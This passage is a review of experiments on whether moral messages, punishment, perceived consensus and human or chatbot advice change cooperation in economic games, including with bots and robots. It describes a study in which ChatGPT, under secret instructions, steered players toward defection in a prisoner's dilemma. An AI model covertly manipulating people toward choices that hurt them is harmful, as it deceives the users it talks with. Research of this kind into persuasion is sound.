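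But the effect faded, and by the final rounds the groups with moral messages no longer contributed significantly more than the others. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that students who met a selfish partner could respond only by contributing less, which then discouraged others. So they ran a second experiment, with 136 students, in which players could also punish their partners. A player gave up a quarter of a point to take one point away from the partner.

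The golden rule message and punishment worked only in combination. With punishment available, the message immediately raised contributions by 3.11 points, and in round 20 they were still 1.93 points higher than in round 10. In the groups with a blank message, contributions were 0.26 points lower in round 20 than in round 10. Punishment alone did not stop the decline, since contributions fell over the first ten rounds, before anyone had seen a message.

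Two further experiments examined why the message worked. In one, the computer drew a message for each student separately, so students knew there was at most a 50% chance that their partner had seen the golden rule. The golden rule raised contributions by 1.52 points in the next round, compared with 3.27 when the whole group had seen it (p = 0.01). In the other, some students learned that their partner had seen a blank screen. The golden rule still raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for a blank message. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that the message changes both what people expect of others and what they want to do.

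The evidence about what people want is stronger than the evidence about what they expect. The golden rule had a larger effect on students who knew that their partner had not seen it than on students who thought the partner might have. If expectations mattered as much as the first comparison suggests, the effect should have been smallest on the students who knew. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The students who knew played only one more round, and each point was worth more money to them.

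A reminder therefore has a larger effect than the argument from Bicchieri's conditions implies, at least when everyone hears it and can enforce the rule. With a machine partner, the part of this effect that depends on expectations would require people to believe that the machine responds to moral appeals.

### Whether the rule covers a machine

People apply rules about sharing to machines, but less strictly than to people. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) report five online studies with 7,917 people. Their game has four roles. A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary who has none. A Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a Helper who refuses. A Trustor then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides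 how much money to send them. The amount triples, and the receiver chooses how much to return. Bots could fill every role except Trustor.

When the Beneficiary was human, 86% of Helpers shared, and 59% did when it was a bot. With only humans in the game, 47% of participants gave reasons based on principles such as morality, compared with 21% when the Beneficiary was a bot. Participants in a preliminary study did not think that bots feel a desire for money (rated 26 out of 100), but they gave a rating of 65 to the claim that bots behave as if they want it.

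People also had less reason to fear disapproval for keeping money from a bot. Punishers acted against 48% of Helpers who kept money from a person and 27% of those who kept it from a bot. Trustors sent 54 percentage points more of their money to Helpers who had shared with a person than to those who had not, but only 36 points more when the Beneficiary was a bot. Most of that difference came from leniency toward Helpers who had given a bot nothing. Trustors sent them 27% of their money, compared with 14% for Helpers who had given a person nothing. If moral messages last only when people enforce the rule, a message about treating a machine well would probably fade sooner than the golden rule did in Berkeley.

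These differences might reflect uncertainty about the rule more than rejection of it. Makovi and colleagues asked another 2,514 people what Helpers and Punishers should do and how many others would agree. Participants consistently underestimated the agreement. The gap in trust between Helpers who shared and Helpers who didn't was about 2.6 points wider among participants who expected ten points more agreement that Helpers should share. These decisions were hypothetical, though, and other differences between people could explain the pattern.

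Two studies tested an obvious remedy, telling people about the consensus. In one, Trustors from the earlier experiment returned about a year later and learned that 93% of participants in a similar study had said Helpers should share. The extra trust that bots earned by sharing with people rose from 44 to 55 points (p = 0.003), about what people had earned by sharing with each other. The extra trust that people earned by sharing with bots did not change detectably. The other study randomly assigned who heard that a majority favoured sharing, and the results were reversed. People who shared with bots earned 46 points of extra trust instead of 37 (p = 0.009), while the message had no detectable effect for bots that shared.

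Both designs leave room for other explanations. In the first, everyone received the message the second time, so its effect can't be separated from anything else that changed in a year. In the second, Makovi and colleagues left out participants who didn't believe the message, and the group sizes suggest that only the informed groups lost people this way (223 to 251 members, against about 300 in the others). Those who believed it may already have approved of sharing with bots. Pooling the two studies gave a positive effect for people who shared with bots, but an interval that included zero for bots that shared.

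Even a solid effect would not show that the message makes people cooperate with machines, because the message changed how much Trustors rewarded sharing, not how many Helpers shared. More generous rewards might encourage Helpers to share with bots later, but the studies with messages did not test this.

A message about a robot's fate had a much larger effect on how much people gave. Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023), in *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, asked Chinese participants to divide an imaginary 100 yuan with a human or a robot. In their largest experiment, with 128 people, half of the participants first read a warning that if they gave too little, a human partner would be left penniless, and a robot partner would go without maintenance and end up as scrap. The table shows the average gift in yuan.

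| | Human partner | Robot partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.7 | 1.9 | 32.8 |
| Warning | 37.9 | 34.4 | 3.6 |

The warning narrowed the gap by an estimated 29 yuan (interaction effect, 95% interval about 15 to 43), closing nearly all of it. The remaining gap could be anything from 9 yuan in the robot's favour to 16 in the human's. In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues found much the same when participants heard that their partner would publicly evaluate their gift. Giving to the robot rose from 12 yuan to 34, while giving to the human hardly changed.

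Chen and colleagues describe the warning as a moral constraint, but it contains no rule about what people ought to do. Participants learn from it that the robot needs the money and why, and people normally have no reason to believe that a robot needs money. This fits von Schenk and colleagues' finding that generosity depends on whether anyone benefits from the machine's earnings. Giving away imaginary money is also easy, and some of the published statistics are inconsistent. A t value of 1.363 is reported with p < 0.001, and two averages reappear in different experiments, identical to two decimal places.

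It is less clear why the warning had so little effect when the partner was human. *"Do the right thing" for whom* (2020) describes an experiment in which people gave more after reading that the other person relied on them. Chen's participants may already have assumed that a human partner relied on them.

### Advice from outside the game

An adviser has no move to announce and nothing to gain from the listener's choice. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut*, compared advice from humans and from generative AI in three one-shot games that people played with each other. In a stag hunt, players could take a safe 50 tokens or try for 100, which they got only if their partner also tried. In a two-player public goods game, each contributed token returned 0.75 to each player. The third was a dictator game. The human advice came from earlier players, who had to write at least three sentences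 for someone about to play.

Advice from humans and machines made people more prosocial, and human advice had the larger effect. Babin and Chauhan estimate the effect of advice at 14% for choosing the better joint outcome in the stag hunt, 19% for contributions in the public goods game and 8% for gifts in the dictator game. Players also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

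The advice differed in content as well as source. Human advisers wrote more specific and more norm-oriented advice, while the AI guided people through the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy. People may therefore have responded to the norms in the text, regardless of who wrote it. The materials for an earlier version, *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024), show that in one condition participants chose which kind of adviser to hear from, and those who chose a human may have been more cooperative to begin with. Giving everyone the same text under different labels would separate these explanations. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, found no significant difference in how often people in a trust game followed advice from ChatGPT and from another participant.

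Chatbots can also persuade people not to cooperate. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, had 500 Americans play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with another person. Most could first chat for four minutes with ChatGPT, which had secret instructions to promote either cooperation or defection. The researchers told half of these participants about their chatbot's bias and said that their partner's chatbot had the same one. The table gives the cooperation rates implied by their statistical model. Among participants without a chatbot, 79% cooperated.

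| Chatbot's instructions | Bias not disclosed | Bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Promote cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promote defection | 54% | 26% |

Disclosing the chatbot's bias made its advice more effective in both directions, although Aharon and colleagues had expected people to ignore a chatbot they knew to be biased. This was probably because the disclosure also told participants what advice their partner was getting. Participants' beliefs about their partner shifted with the chatbot's bias, and when asked hypothetically, most preferred to cooperate if their partner would. This resembles the Berkeley result that a moral message has more effect when everyone knows that the others have seen it.

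The advice to defect had a larger effect than the advice to cooperate, possibly because cooperation had less room to rise. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, only about 51% of people had cooperated without advice. The chatbot's reasoning was sometimes unsound. In one example, it claimed that cooperating would maximise the player's earnings, which is false in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

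An outside voice can also just describe the game. In *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*, Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 265 people, who each played one of five farmers threatened by a spreading pest. Each farmer received 5 coins a year for up to 15 years and could spend some on pest control. If the group spent c coins in a year, the chance of stopping the pest was 0.2c/(1 + 0.2c). Farmers lost everything if the pest reached their land. When the other four farmers paid 3 coins each, a fifth who also paid 3 raised the chance only from 71% to 75%, so the temptation to let others pay was strong.

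The other farmers were programs that the researchers presented as people, and the pest followed a script whatever participants did. After six of the years, a cartoon robot called Pat commented on the game. Some participants read about the game's main features, such as the pest being less likely to spread when farmers contribute more. Others read about the consequences of players' choices, such as 3 coins from each farmer cutting the risk to 25%. Another group read a mixture of the two.

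| Pat's comments | Average payment in the year after a comment | Coins left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 35.7 |
| Features of the game | 3.62 | 30.5 |
| Consequences of choices | 3.13 | 36.9 |
| Both | 3.37 | 32.5 |

Comments on the game's features raised contributions in the following year by 0.4 coins (p = 0.003). However, the size of the test statistic implies that Renoux and colleagues treated each person's six decisions as if they came from six people, which overstates the evidence. Over the whole game, the amounts participants had left did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.126). The comments again seem to have acted like a reminder whose effect fades, although Pat never said what players ought to do.

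Renoux and colleagues also suggest that comments on consequences made people slightly more selfish. They base this mainly on an exploratory analysis of individual sentences. People who read that their contribution affected both their bonus and the pest kept more coins than people who didn't read this (p = 0.04), but the other five sentences about consequences had no significant effect. Even if none of the six had an effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result. Mentioning the bonus could plausibly draw attention to it, but the experiment is weak evidence for that.

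In all of these advice experiments, participants believed or had been led to believe that they were playing with people. The results therefore show that a machine can influence cooperation between humans, but they don't show that advice changes how people treat a machine. When Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues advised players to treat a bot as a human, cooperation hardly changed, but that advice appealed to self-interest rather than to a norm.

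### Giving the remark to the announcer

An experiment could test how an outside voice affects cooperation with a machine by having the remark come from a source other than the partner. In the Milan experiment, a recorded voice called the game director already read out the instructions, and Maggioni and Rossignoli proposed that it also comment on bad rounds. They compare this reminder to those in studies where mentioning the Ten Commandments or an honour code encouraged honesty.

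The Berkeley results make the reminder explanation more plausible. The Milan researchers measured a single decision right after the remark, when moral messages have their largest effect. If the remark was only a reminder, its effect should fade over later rounds unless players can punish each other. Under this explanation, the similar increases with the robot and the doctoral student would also mean that students thought the rule covered both.

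The proposal has a practical difficulty because most of the Milan remarks were apologies, and a recorded announcer cannot apologise for a choice it didn't make or hint that it will cooperate next time. It could only point out that both players could have earned 6 euros and suggest cooperating in the next round. If this worked less well than the original remark, either the missing apology or the change of speaker could be the reason.

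A fair test would therefore compare three conditions: the partner speaks the announcer's exact words, the announcer speaks them, or nobody does. Running all three with both a human and a robot partner makes six groups. If the announcer did as well as the partner, the words would be enough, whoever spoke them. If the partner did better, it would matter that the other player was the one speaking. If the announcer's words worked with a human partner but not with a robot, students would seem to accept the rule but not to think it covers robots.

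Such an experiment would need about 1,350 students, assuming six groups of about 225, the size the Milan design would have needed to test whether the remark closed the gap. With the human and robot partners pooled, it could reliably detect a difference of about 9 percentage points between the partner's voice and the announcer's, but it could easily miss a smaller one.
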